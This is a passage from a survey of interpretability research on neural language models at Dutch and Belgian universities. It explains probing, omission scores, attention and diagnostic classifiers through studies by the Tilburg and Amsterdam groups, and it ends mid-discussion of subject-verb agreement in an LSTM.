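# Dutch and Belgian university research on interpreting neural language models

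## The research groups and the ideas needed to follow their work

A neural language model is a network trained to predict words from their context. Interpretability researchers try to find out what such a network has learned and how it turns input words into a prediction. Since the mid-2010s, a handful of universities in the Netherlands and Belgium have produced a good deal of this research. Linguists and cognitive scientists there began studying how language models work years before ChatGPT made the models famous. Two of them, at Tilburg, helped found BlackboxNLP, the workshop where much of the field meets.

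### Why a right answer is not enough

Take the sentence "The letters from my aunt are late." A model that works from left to right gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The letters from my aunt". English requires the plural because the subject is "letters", even though the singular "aunt" comes right before the verb. The model may get this right by keeping track of the subject. It may also use a simpler rule, such as matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, which gives the same answer here. Or it may have seen phrases like "the letters are late" so often in its training text that it hardly needed grammar.

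More test sentences help up to a point. "Near the letters my aunt is asleep" exposes a model that matches the verb to the first noun, because that noun is plural and the subject is singular. But each new test only detects a shortcut that somebody thought of, and a perfect score doesn't show how the model will handle kinds of sentences nobody tested.

Anyone who has a language model's file can read the numbers inside it, but there are millions or billions of them and none has a label. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describing a project that the Dutch groups share, argues that this problem becomes more pressing as models become more accurate, because once they are good enough to affect people and businesses, somebody has to check their reliability, look for biases and account for particular outcomes. Antske Fokkens, who works there, asks what information language models' representations contain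 and how the models use it. Many of the field's disputes come from treating evidence that a model contains some piece of information as evidence that the model uses it.

### Hidden states, LSTMs and transformers

A network can only do arithmetic, so every word enters as a list of numbers. A hidden state, also called a representation, is the list of numbers the network computes for a word or time step on the way to its output. In the example the important one sits at "aunt", because the model works out the next word from it. It might hold several hundred numbers in an older model and several thousand in a current one. Call it h. Each word w in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers u, and the model compares the two:

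P(w | context) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h)

The dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add to one. If the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the dot product of h with the numbers for "are" must be larger than with those for "is". The equation doesn't show which entries of h encode the plural or how that information got there.

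Before transformers, the standard way to compute hidden states was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. It keeps a memory list c next to its hidden state h, and updates both at every word:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here g is new content the network might store, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The lists f, i and o are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. They set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much to output, respectively. The GRU, a related network, has fewer gates. The gates could help the network match a verb to its subject. At "letters", the network would write "plural" into some entry of c. For that entry, f would stay close to 1 through "from my aunt", and o would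 release the plural in time for the verb. Any such mechanism would have to come from training, which adjusts the network to improve its predictions, so researchers have to check whether it exists.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no memory passed along from word to word. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. In each layer every token can draw on other tokens (in a left-to-right model, only on itself and earlier ones). For each token the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weight that token i gives to token j is

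a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the key. The weights for one token add up to 1. The network then takes the average of the values v, weighted by a, transforms it and adds it to what the token's representation already was. Real models run many of these calculations side by side in every layer, with a further processing step after each round.

Suppose that "aunt" gives a weight of 0.6 to "letters", 0.2 to itself and the remaining 0.2 to "The", "from" and "my". The weight of 0.6 is not enough to show that the model used "letters" to find the plural. Each weight multiplies a value, so if the value at "letters" is close to zero, "letters" contributes almost nothing. The old representation of "aunt" also carries over, whatever the weights are. And from the second layer on, the position under "letters" already holds a blend of several words. Researchers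 therefore distinguish attention weights from context mixing, the degree to which a token's representation actually takes in information from other tokens at a given layer. In *Transformer-specific interpretability*, a tutorial from Amsterdam and Tilburg, Mohebbi, Jumelet, Hanna and colleagues (2024) treat context mixing as the basic property of the architecture. They also warn that methods designed to work on any kind of model can give misleading results on transformers.

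### Probes, attributions and what makes an explanation good

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off hidden states. To look for number, a researcher feeds the model thousands of sentence openings like "The letters from my aunt", saves the hidden state at the last word each time, and labels it "singular" or "plural" after the subject. The probe learns one weight for each entry of h, plus a constant b:

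P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Researchers then test the probe on new sentences. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. If the probe is right 95 percent of the time, the hidden states contain the subject's number in a form that a simple formula can extract, though the model may not use it to choose the verb form. The ILLC lab in Amsterdam proposed this method in 2016 as "diagnostic classification". According to the lab's overview, *Our research*, two other groups published very similar ideas at about the same time, and the name "probing", from one of those papers, stuck.

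Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version changes a word and measures the effect. Suppose a model gives "are" six times the probability of "is" after "The letters from my aunt". Replacing "letters" with "letter" makes "is" eight times as likely as "are", while replacing "my" with "your" changes nothing, so "letters" gets a high score and "my" gets none. These scores depend on the replacements chosen. Replacing "letters" with "parcels" would also have changed nothing, and "letters" would have scored zero. An attribution always compares the input with some alternative, even when the method doesn't make that alternative explicit. Other methods use gradients, which calculate how much the output would shift if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. Different methods often rank the same words differently, so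 someone has to determine which ranking is right.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Suppose a model picked "are" because of the word "from", having learned from its training text that nouns before "from" are mostly plural. An explanation that highlights "from" would be faithful, but nearly everyone would think it was a mistake. An explanation that highlights "letters", the plural subject, would be plausible but false. Researchers who evaluate explanations by asking people which one looks better would therefore favor the false one.

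Language models that explain themselves in fluent prose make this worse. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) note that models explain their own answers convincingly, but the reasoning steps tend to lack grounding that anyone can verify. Being faithful also has a practical drawback, since a complete account of a computation with billions of numbers is no use to a reader. Willem Zuidema of Amsterdam made this point in a talk called "Too Much Information" at the consultancy Deloitte in December 2025, according to *Events*, InDeep's log of the Dutch groups' joint activities.

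### The Dutch groups

Zuidema, whom colleagues call Jelle, is an associate professor at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) of the University of Amsterdam. He came to neural networks from an interest in how brains handle language, and ILLC describes a long-term aim of contributing in turn to linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. His Amsterdam colleagues Tom Lentz and Ashley Burgoyne study the melody of speech and music. Ivan Titov, a professor at both Edinburgh and Amsterdam, approaches the subject from machine learning. His listed interests include editing a model's knowledge without retraining and whether the reasoning a model writes out matches how it reached its answer.

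At the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Fokkens is a professor and leads the Computational Linguistics and Text Mining Lab (CLTL) with Piek Vossen. She came to interpretability partly through a project on a Dutch biographical archive. There she approached the problem from the user's side, working on how historians can judge a tool's output when they don't know how the tool works.

At Tilburg, Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała started from the question of how children learn language. Alishahi builds computational models of how people acquire language, and Chrupała studies how a machine could learn language from speech and images. InDeep's *Members*, a set of biographies from 2023, lists both as associate professors, but Tilburg University now lists Alishahi as a professor.

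Arianna Bisazza, whose background is in machine translation, runs the InCLow team at Groningen ("Interpretable, Cognitively inspired, Low-resource Language Models"). The team studies how to build language technology that works for many languages, and what people can learn about human language by doing so. Her former PhD student Gabriele Sarti won the European Association for Machine Translation's award for the best 2025 dissertation. Jaap Jumelet, who wrote his dissertation on interpretability in Amsterdam, is now a postdoctoral researcher in Groningen.

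At Radboud University in Nijmegen, Louis ten Bosch specialises in automatic speech recognition, and Iris Hendrickx works on text mining and hand-annotated texts. Ten Bosch was a guest researcher there by December 2025, according to a talk announcement from the German research centre SFB 1102 (*Latest News*, 2025). Hendrickx is an assistant professor and in January 2026 was recruiting a postdoc to work on explainable AI in museums and archives (Hendrickx, *Job vacancy Postdoc Position*, 2026).

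### InDeep

Since 2021 these five universities have worked together in a consortium called InDeep, which Zuidema leads. The Dutch Research Agenda, a programme of the research council NWO that pays universities to work with companies and public bodies, funds InDeep. The government's list of awards, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Nationale Wetenschapsagenda*, lists the grant as 1.9 million euros. The researchers' project page, InterpretingDL's *InDeep*, lists it as 2 million, rounded up, plus contributions in kind. InDeep was one of 21 consortia in a funding round worth more than 93 million euros, according to the University of Groningen's *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020).

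The partners outside the universities include the telecoms company KPN, Deloitte, the recruitment-software firm Textkernel, the applied research organisation TNO, Chordify (which works out the chords of songs) and muZIEum, a museum in Nijmegen about living with blindness. The 2020 list of awards also includes Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, but it is not among the partners on the project's own page.

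InterpretingDL sorts the planned applications into three kinds of task:

- "Justification" means giving users meaningful feedback about a result, for instance when a system searches legal or medical documents.
- "Augmentation" means using knowledge from outside deep learning to make a model perform better, as in machine translation or music recommendation.
- "Interaction" means letting users change how the system behaves, for instance by adapting a speech recogniser to an accent it handles badly.

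Only justification is explanation in the everyday sense. The other two use interpretability to improve or steer a system. Radboud University's *InDeep* describes understanding which applications need which techniques as the core of the project. This is a sensible aim, since a method that satisfies a linguist may be useless to a lawyer. The plans discuss concerns about reliability, bias and accountability, but do not mention catastrophe.

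InDeep was due to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026 but has run over. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam lists its part as active until 31 August 2027, and the consortium announced a public evening in Amsterdam for 9 October 2026, *What if… we want to maintain control over AI?*, with sessions on copyright, regulation and geopolitics. The pace of the dissertations also suggests an overrun. The first of the consortium's seven PhD students to finish, Sarti, defended only on 11 December 2025, about six months before the planned end.

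### The Belgian groups

No Belgian university is in InDeep, and a likely reason is that the Belgian researchers came from other disciplines and had other problems in mind. The funding rules don't seem to be the reason, because the University of Antwerp appears in the same Officiële Bekendmakingen list as a partner in a project on sea dikes. Luc De Raedt's group at KU Leuven comes from the branch of machine learning that works with logic and probability, and builds neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Thomas Demeester, a machine-learning researcher at Ghent, has worked with the group on these systems. David Martens at Antwerp comes from data mining in business, where the task is usually to explain a decision, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan.

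Antwerp also has a computational linguistics group like those in the Dutch cities. Walter Daelemans, a full professor in the linguistics department there, describes his work in *Curriculum Vitae* as language processing, machine learning and AI. Dutch and Belgian researchers do have some contact. Zuidema, for example, was a senior fellow in Brussels in 2025, according to BrIAS's *Willem Zuidema*. But the Leuven and Antwerp lines of work developed without InDeep and take a different approach. Zuidema or Alishahi would take a trained network and ask what it has learned about plurals, whereas De Raedt would rather build a network in which some of the rules are readable from the start.

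## Tilburg's models that learn language from pictures and speech, 2015 to 2018

A conventional speech recogniser learns from thousands of hours of speech that people have transcribed by hand. Children learn without transcripts, by hearing people talk while they look around, and much of what they hear has nothing to do with what they see. *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (Chrupała, 2021) describes a model from 2002 whose makers recorded adults playing with infants and toys, shoes and keys. Even in these recordings, only about 8 percent of the words could be linked to something visible, and the model learned fewer than 20 words.

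Alishahi and Chrupała wanted to study this kind of learning on a larger scale. By 2015 they could use MS-COCO, a collection published by other researchers. It contained well over 100,000 everyday photographs, each with at least five short captions written by online workers. The Tilburg group trained networks to match captions to photographs without giving the networks any grammar or, in the later experiments, word boundaries.

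A network that finds the right photograph for a caption may have learned to recognize words and speech sounds, as children do, or it may have learned a shortcut that happens to work for captions. The group had to examine the network's hidden states to find out which.

### Two pathways and the omission score

Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi (2015), in *Learning language through pictures*, introduced the first of these networks, IMAGINET. Two GRUs read the caption side by side, word by word. They share the lists of numbers that stand for the words and otherwise work separately. The textual pathway is an ordinary language model, which predicts the next word at every step. The visual pathway waits until the caption ends and then predicts the photograph, or rather a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing image-recognition network computes for the photograph. Training minimises a weighted sum of the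 two errors:

L = 0.1 × L_text + 0.9 × L_image

When the group scrambled the word order of the captions, the network became substantially worse at picking the right photograph. For example, given a caption about kitchen utensils hanging from a board, it treated the utensils as the topic, but after scrambling it treated the kitchen as the topic.

Scrambling is a crude test because it damages the whole sentence at once. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed one word at a time instead. They took the hidden state h at the end of the full sentence S, took it again for the sentence without word i, and compared the two:

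omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h(S), h(S without word i))

The cosine similarity of two lists, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. So a score near 0 means that the word made hardly any difference. Suppose that hidden states had only two entries and that "a dog sleeps" gave (4, 3), a list of length 5:

| Word removed | New hidden state | Cosine similarity | Omission score |
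|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| "sleeps" | (5, 0) | (20 + 0) / 25 = 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "dog" | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) / 25 = 0.60 | 0.40 |

This network would depend most on "dog". The omission score is a form of feature attribution that compares the sentence with and without a given word. But removing "dog" leaves "a sleeps", which is ungrammatical, so part of the 0.40 might come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of "dog".

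One of the real captions was "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". In the visual pathway, "baby" and "bed" had high scores and "laptop" had a lower one. The network retrieved a photograph of a baby on a bed with a laptop when given the full caption, and one of a man lying on a bed when "baby" was removed. The textual pathway's scores were much more even across the sentence.

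The same difference appeared across the captions of 5,000 photographs. In the visual pathway, nouns scored highest, followed by adjectives and then verbs, while function words such as "the" and "of" scored low. The visual pathway was more sensitive than the textual pathway to subjects, direct objects, adjectives that modify a noun, and numerals. The textual pathway was more sensitive to determiners, prepositions, pronouns, auxiliaries and finite verbs. Most of this is expected, and Kádár and colleagues treat it as a check that their method works. The low scores for verbs are less expected, since a caption's verb often describes what is happening in the picture. These scores may mean that predicting still images is a poor way to learn verbs.

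All this could still come from a fixed list of important words. To find out whether the networks treated the same word differently in different places, Kádár and colleagues tried to predict the omission scores with linear regression. They fitted it on 100,000 words and tested it on the remaining 160,000 or so. They also included a separate language model that had nothing to do with pictures, and a network that predicted the photograph from a plain sum of the words, so that word order could not affect it. The table gives the share of the variation in the scores that the regression explained:

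| Network | Word only | Word and position | Word and grammatical function | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pathway | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |
| Textual pathway | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Sum of words | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |

Position matters a lot in the two language models, because the most recent words are the most useful for predicting the next one. For the visual pathway, Kádár and colleagues conclude that grammatical function matters even after accounting for the word and its position. The table supports this only weakly. Adding position and function improves the prediction by 0.033 for the visual pathway, but also by 0.016 for the network that sums words, which has no access to either. The researchers attribute the summing network's gain to words that were missing from the fitting data,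 which may well inflate the visual pathway's gain too.

Individual words are better evidence. Seven words, including "baby", "dog" and "zebra", scored high as the subject of a caption and low as the second half of a pair, as in "a cow and its baby eating grass". But these were among the words for which grammatical function made the most difference, so they don't show how large the effect usually is. The visual pathway also gave extra weight to the start of the sentence, where captions tend to mention the main object.

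An earlier version of the article, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, examined single entries of the hidden state. In one hand-picked example, an entry in the visual pathway rose a little at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". The 20 contexts in which it was highest all contained several foods. The entry seems to respond to a food that comes after another food, which would require some memory of the first.

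### From phonemes to pictures

IMAGINET received sentences already split into words, but children have to find the words themselves. Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, therefore used a speech synthesiser's pronunciation rules to turn the MS-COCO captions into strings of phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish one word from another (as in "pad" and "pat"). They removed the word boundaries and trained three stacked GRU layers to predict the photograph each caption described.

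The network put the right photograph among its top five, out of 5,000, for 18.0 percent of captions. A network that read whole words managed 20.5 percent, and one that summed the words without regard to order managed 15.8 percent. So the phoneme network did better than an unordered set of words, even though nobody had told it what the words were. Gelderloos and Chrupała then compared its layers:

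| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for word boundaries | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with human ratings of similar meaning | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with difference in sound | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Average distance of shared phonemes from the sentence's end | 12.1 | 14.9 | 16.8 |

For the first row, a probe predicted whether a word ended at a given phoneme. Always predicting "no" would give an accuracy of 0.71. A classifier given only the latest two phonemes reached 0.87, and one given the latest four reached 0.95, so even the first layer held no more information about word boundaries than a very short stretch of sound does.

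For the next two rows, Gelderloos and Chrupała took 3,000 pairs of English words and measured how similar the network's representations of the two words in each pair were. They compared this similarity with people's ratings of how related the words are, and with the number of phoneme changes needed to turn one word into the other. In higher layers, the similarity depends more on the words' meaning and less on their sound.

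For the last row, they found each sentence's nearest neighbour, the sentence with the most similar representation, and noted where the two overlapped. In layer 1, the neighbour of "A metallic bench on a path in the park" was about a man cycling on a path in a park, and the two matched mostly in their final words. In layer 3, the neighbour was about a stone park bench. The higher layers keep information from earlier in the sentence.

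The top layer retains some information about form. The correlation with sound in layer 3 is −0.15, about twice as strong as in the human ratings (−0.08).

### From recorded speech to pictures

Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, moved on to sound. Their network receives a short list of numbers describing the sound spectrum for every hundredth of a second. A first layer shortens this sequence, and four or five recurrent layers, similar to the GRU, process it. The network then takes a weighted average over time to produce one list for the whole utterance, called the embedding. It also converts the photograph to a list of the same length.

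Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. If u is a spoken caption, i its photograph, u′ a caption of some other photograph, and d one minus the cosine similarity, the error is

max(0, α + d(u, i) − d(u′, i))

This term is zero once the right caption is closer to the photograph than the wrong caption is, by at least the margin α. A second term compares the caption with the right photograph and a wrong one in the same way.

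The group used two datasets, whose sizes Chrupała gives in the survey. Flickr8K has 8,000 photographs and 46 hours of captions read aloud by 183 people. The group made the other by running the MS-COCO captions through Google's speech synthesiser, which produced 601 hours of speech in a single clean voice. On the human speech, the group's speech network put the right photograph in its top ten 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent for an earlier speech model and 49.4 percent for a network that read the written captions. On the synthetic speech it reached 44.4 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for text. The speech network did better than the text network with misspelled captions, such as one describing a yellow and white "birtd", where only the speech network found the bird.

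Chrupała and colleagues tested each layer for form and for meaning. In one test of form, a probe received a layer's average hidden state for an utterance and the sound of a word, and predicted whether the word occurred in the utterance. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate. The highest accuracy was 65 percent for human speech, from layer 3 of 4, and 79 percent for synthetic speech, from layer 4 of 5.

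Chrupała and colleagues tested how the network represented meaning, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The network's similarities agreed increasingly with these ratings up to layer 4, then less in layer 5. The researchers suspected that layer 5 had become specialised in MS-COCO captions. When they switched to MS-COCO sentences and replaced the human ratings with a text network's similarities, agreement rose from the first layer to the last.

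They also tested whether a probe could distinguish the words in 34 pairs that sound the same, such as "sale" and "sail", which differ only in context. The probe generally did better on higher layers. It failed completely on "peaking" and "peeking", because almost every "peaking" in the captions was a misspelling of "peeking".

They summarise the pattern as lower layers encoding form and higher layers encoding meaning. This describes the trend fairly, but "lower" is relative, because layer 4 of 5 worked best for detecting a word in synthetic speech.

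### Where the phonemes are

In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) looked for representations of phonemes in the network trained on synthetic speech. The network had received no phoneme labels during training. The paper won the best paper award at CoNLL 2017, a conference on computational language learning.

First they trained a probe to identify the phoneme at each point in 5,000 utterances. Always guessing the most common phoneme would be wrong 89 percent of the time. The probe did much better even on the raw sound features, and made the fewest errors on recurrent layers 1 and 2.

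Because a probe learns from labels, the researchers added a test that needs no training. It compares syllables in threes, such as "be", "me" and "my". "Me" shares a consonant with "my", while "be" shares no sound with it, so a representation that captures phonemes should place "me" closer to "my" than "be" is. Over 34,288 such triples, the raw sound features gave 72 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 84 percent in the second recurrent layer, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth and 67 percent in the embedding.

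Alishahi and colleagues also grouped the phonemes by the similarity of their representations in the first recurrent layer. The groups largely matched the classes that linguists use, such as vowels and fricatives. The exceptions made some sense, because "b" and "g" ended up near certain vowels that involve similar positions of the lips or tongue.

The last test used 25 pairs of synonyms. The group synthesised each sentence with one synonym and then with the other, and used a probe to identify which version a representation came from. This would be impossible if the representation held only meaning. The probe made few errors on any of the recurrent layers and many more on the embedding. So the top recurrent layer still holds a good deal of information about sound, and the network loses much of it in the final averaging step.

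### Information the network may not use

These networks had advantages that children lack. The image-recognition network they relied on had been trained on photographs labelled by people, so it could already sort images into named categories. Captions also match their pictures far more reliably than everyday talk matches what a child sees, as Chrupała acknowledges. The phoneme results come from one synthetic voice, whereas a child must cope with many speakers and background noise. The experiments show that some linguistic structure can emerge from matching speech to pictures, but they are not evidence that children learn it the same way.

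Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi could also predict an utterance's length from the recurrent layers, and more accurately than from the embedding. They suspect that the network learns to discard length because it is of little help in finding a photograph. If they are right, the probe detected information in the hidden states that the network hardly used, which is a further problem with probing.

It is less clear whether the networks rely on phonemes. A network has to tell "bear" from "pear" to find the right animal or fruit, but it could do so with whole syllables or some other pattern of sound, and a probe could still recover the phonemes from that. The 2017 phoneme study also did not include an untrained network for comparison, as Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) later pointed out in *Analyzing analytical methods*.

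A direct test would remove the phoneme information from a layer and check whether the network gets worse at finding photographs. None of the Tilburg speech experiments of 2017 did this. The omission score comes closer, because it measures the effect of changing the input. It can show that the visual pathway depends on "baby", but not whether the pathway represents "baby" as the subject of the sentence or just as a noun near the beginning.

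## Diagnostic classifiers in Amsterdam, 2016 to 2018

The Tilburg group could show that a network's hidden states contained information about phonemes, but could not show that the network used it to find photographs. Willem Zuidema and his students at the University of Amsterdam had the same problem with grammar, and in 2018 they tested directly whether a network used the grammatical information they had found in it. They first developed their method on small networks that did arithmetic.

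Dieuwke Hupkes, one of the students, started a PhD in 2015, planning to build a program that combined linguists' knowledge of sentence structure with neural networks. As Hupkes recalls in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), the plan soon stalled because neural networks were much harder to adjust or understand than rule-based models. Hupkes then turned to finding out what networks learn by themselves.

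### A language made of sums

Sentences contain phrases inside phrases. "Natural language research paper" combines "natural language" with "research paper", and each of these combines two words. Linguists had long argued about whether neural networks can handle this kind of nesting. English is poorly suited to settling the question, because the meaning of a sentence is not a single number that a researcher can mark right or wrong, and a network may perform well using only the separate words.

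Sara Veldhoen's 2015 master's thesis introduced a language without these problems. Its words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and brackets, and the meaning of a sentence is its numerical value. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, which a network can't ignore because of the minus signs. For example, (8 − (5 − 7)) is 10 and ((8 − 5) − 7) is −4, although the numbers and operators come in the same order.

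In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) trained networks to read such sums one symbol at a time and give the answer at the end. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) published a longer version, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained 20 GRUs and 20 simple recurrent networks, an older design without gates. Each network had a hidden state of only 15 values. The training set contained 3,000 sums for each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers). The test sums had up to nine numbers, or 33 symbols, and included lengths the networks had never seen.

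Three of the simple networks failed even on sums of three numbers, and it is unclear whether the other 17 learned anything about brackets. Most of the GRUs did well, and their error grew slowly as the sums got longer. So a GRU with a hidden state of 15 numbers can process nested brackets from left to right and end up near the right answer.

The group also trained tree-shaped networks, which Hupkes credits to Veldhoen. A network of this kind receives the bracket structure from outside and works from the innermost brackets outwards. At each pair of brackets it combines the left part, the operator and the right part with the same formula:

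p = tanh(W · [left; operator; right] + b)

Each representation had only two entries, so the researchers could plot it as a point. They trained eight of these networks to decide which of two sums was larger. Six were right 98 to 99 percent of the time, and two did no better than guessing. In the plots, W moved left and right parts onto two nearly perpendicular lines, the operator pushed their total towards one axis for plus and the other for minus, and tanh shifted the result to where the next step could start in the same way. This fully explains how the network adds and subtracts, but its design had already fixed the order of the steps, and nobody knew what order the GRUs followed.

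### What the pictures missed

The researchers first tried visualizing the GRUs too, plotting the 15 entries of the best GRU's hidden state symbol by symbol. The first and twelfth entries changed sharply whenever the network should have switched between adding and subtracting, but the twelfth had little weight in the final answer. The tenth might have tracked the scope of a minus sign. They also plotted how often each gate was almost fully open or closed, which gave some more hints.

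Inspecting the network by eye gave the group only hints. Nobody can check thousands of sums this way, and looking at one entry of the hidden state at a time misses any information that the network spreads over several. The hidden state also had only 15 numbers, while those of the language models the group wanted to understand had hundreds.

### Two ways to do a sum

So the researchers first wrote down procedures that could solve the sums from left to right, then checked which one the hidden states resembled.

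The recursive strategy evaluates the expression inside each pair of brackets separately. When a new bracket opens, it stores the result so far, together with the operator it will need later, and starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it fetches the stored result and combines it with the result from inside the brackets.

The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, so it never has to store earlier results. A "mode", plus or minus, determines whether it adds or subtracts the next number. A minus sign flips the mode. The strategy stores the current mode at an opening bracket and restores it at the matching closing bracket.

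For (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)) the two go as follows:

| Symbol just read | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode | Recursive: current result | Recursive: stored result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | + | 8 | |
| − | 8 | − | 8 | |
| ( ( | 8 | − | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | − | 5 | 8 |
| − | 3 | + | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | + | −2 | 8 |
| ) | 10 | − | −2 | 8 |
| − | 10 | + | −2 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | + | −4 | 8 |
| ) | 12 | − | 12 | |
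| ) | 12 | + | 12 | |

Both strategies reach 12, so the final answer doesn't show which one a network follows, but their intermediate results differ. Right after the 7, a network that follows the cumulative strategy should represent 10 somewhere in its hidden state, and one that follows the recursive strategy should represent −2.

A diagnostic classifier checks for this. The researchers froze the GRU, ran it on many sums and saved the hidden state h after every symbol. They then trained a linear model to predict the value that a strategy requires at that moment:

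predicted value = w · h + b

One such model predicted the running total, another the recursive result and a third the mode. The first two predict a number instead of choosing between classes, so "classifier" is a loose term, which the three researchers came up with while brainstorming. If the predictions are accurate on new sums, the hidden states contain the values that the strategy needs. The model has to be simple, because a powerful one might recover the original symbols from the hidden state and do the sum itself. Simplicity reduces this risk but does not remove it because, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, the score always depends on the classifier and its data as well as on the network.

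The Amsterdam researchers used their probes to test a whole procedure, step by step, whereas most other probes of the time, such as Gelderloos and Chrupała's for word boundaries, tested for a single property.

### What the GRU seemed to be doing

The results clearly favored the cumulative strategy. Over 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the predicted running totals had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the recursive results. Some of that 0.52 is due to the two strategies giving the same results at the beginning and end of a sum, as they do in the table. The classifier for the mode was right 98 to 100 percent of the time on sums of up to five numbers, and 93 percent on sums of nine. These results are for the best of the 20 GRUs, and the others may have learned different solutions.

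In the cumulative strategy, the total changes only when a number arrives, but the classifier's predictions changed slightly at every symbol. The GRU seems to incorporate each number more gradually.

Sums in which every new bracket opens on the right, such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 − 2)))), were a bigger problem. The GRU made its largest errors on these, and the classifiers for the cumulative strategy did badly on them too. Veldhoen and colleagues thought this fitted the strategy, because such sums involve more storage. Hupkes and colleagues later decided that it did not, and they seem to be right. All the closing brackets come after the last number, so the strategy never needs the modes it has stored, and these sums should have been easy.

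Hupkes returned to the puzzle in the dissertation, this time with 20 LSTMs as well, and suggested that the networks might take a shortcut by keeping track of a bracket only when there is a minus in front of it. In a sum like ((((3 − 1) + 5) − 4) − 2), all the brackets open before the first minus, so there is nothing to keep track of. In the difficult sums, a network may soon have to keep track of several such brackets at once. New diagnostic classifiers supported this idea. In nearly all the networks, they could detect whether the current symbol fell within the reach of a minus and how many brackets still had to close before that reach ended. In the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single entry of the hidden state was enough to tell almost perfectly whether the symbol fell within the reach of a minus.

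This account gives more detail than the pictures could. Still, the GRU might represent a 10 after reading the 7 but compute its answer from other information.

### Following a subject to its verb

The next study moved from sums to English. Hupkes and Zuidema designed it, and three master's students, Mario Giulianelli, Jack Harding and Florian Mohnert, ran the experiments. The resulting paper, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli et al., 2018), won the best paper award at BlackboxNLP that year.

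They used an existing language model, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The average of estimates of the 10 economists polled puts…". The subject, "average", is singular, but two plural nouns come between it and the verb. Linguists call such nouns attractors because they can lead both people and models to choose the wrong verb form. The model passes if it gives "puts" a higher probability than "put".

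Gulordava's test had 41 real sentences, each with at least three words between subject and verb, and 369 nonsense versions of them. The nonsense versions keep the grammar but replace the content words with random ones, so that the model can't rely on meaning. The model was right on 78.1 percent of the real sentences and 70.7 percent of the nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues could not explain why these scores were a few points below those Gulordava's group had reported.

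The researchers saved the hidden state h, the memory c and the gates f, i and o of both layers for every word of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. They labelled all of these with the number of the main verb and trained a separate diagnostic classifier for each of the ten components. They tested the classifiers on sentences where the model went on to choose the right verb form and on sentences where it chose the wrong one. The table gives the average accuracy over all positions in the sentence, where guessing would score 0.50:

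| | h | c | f | i | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, model right | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Layer 1, model wrong | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Layer 2, model right | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, model wrong | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

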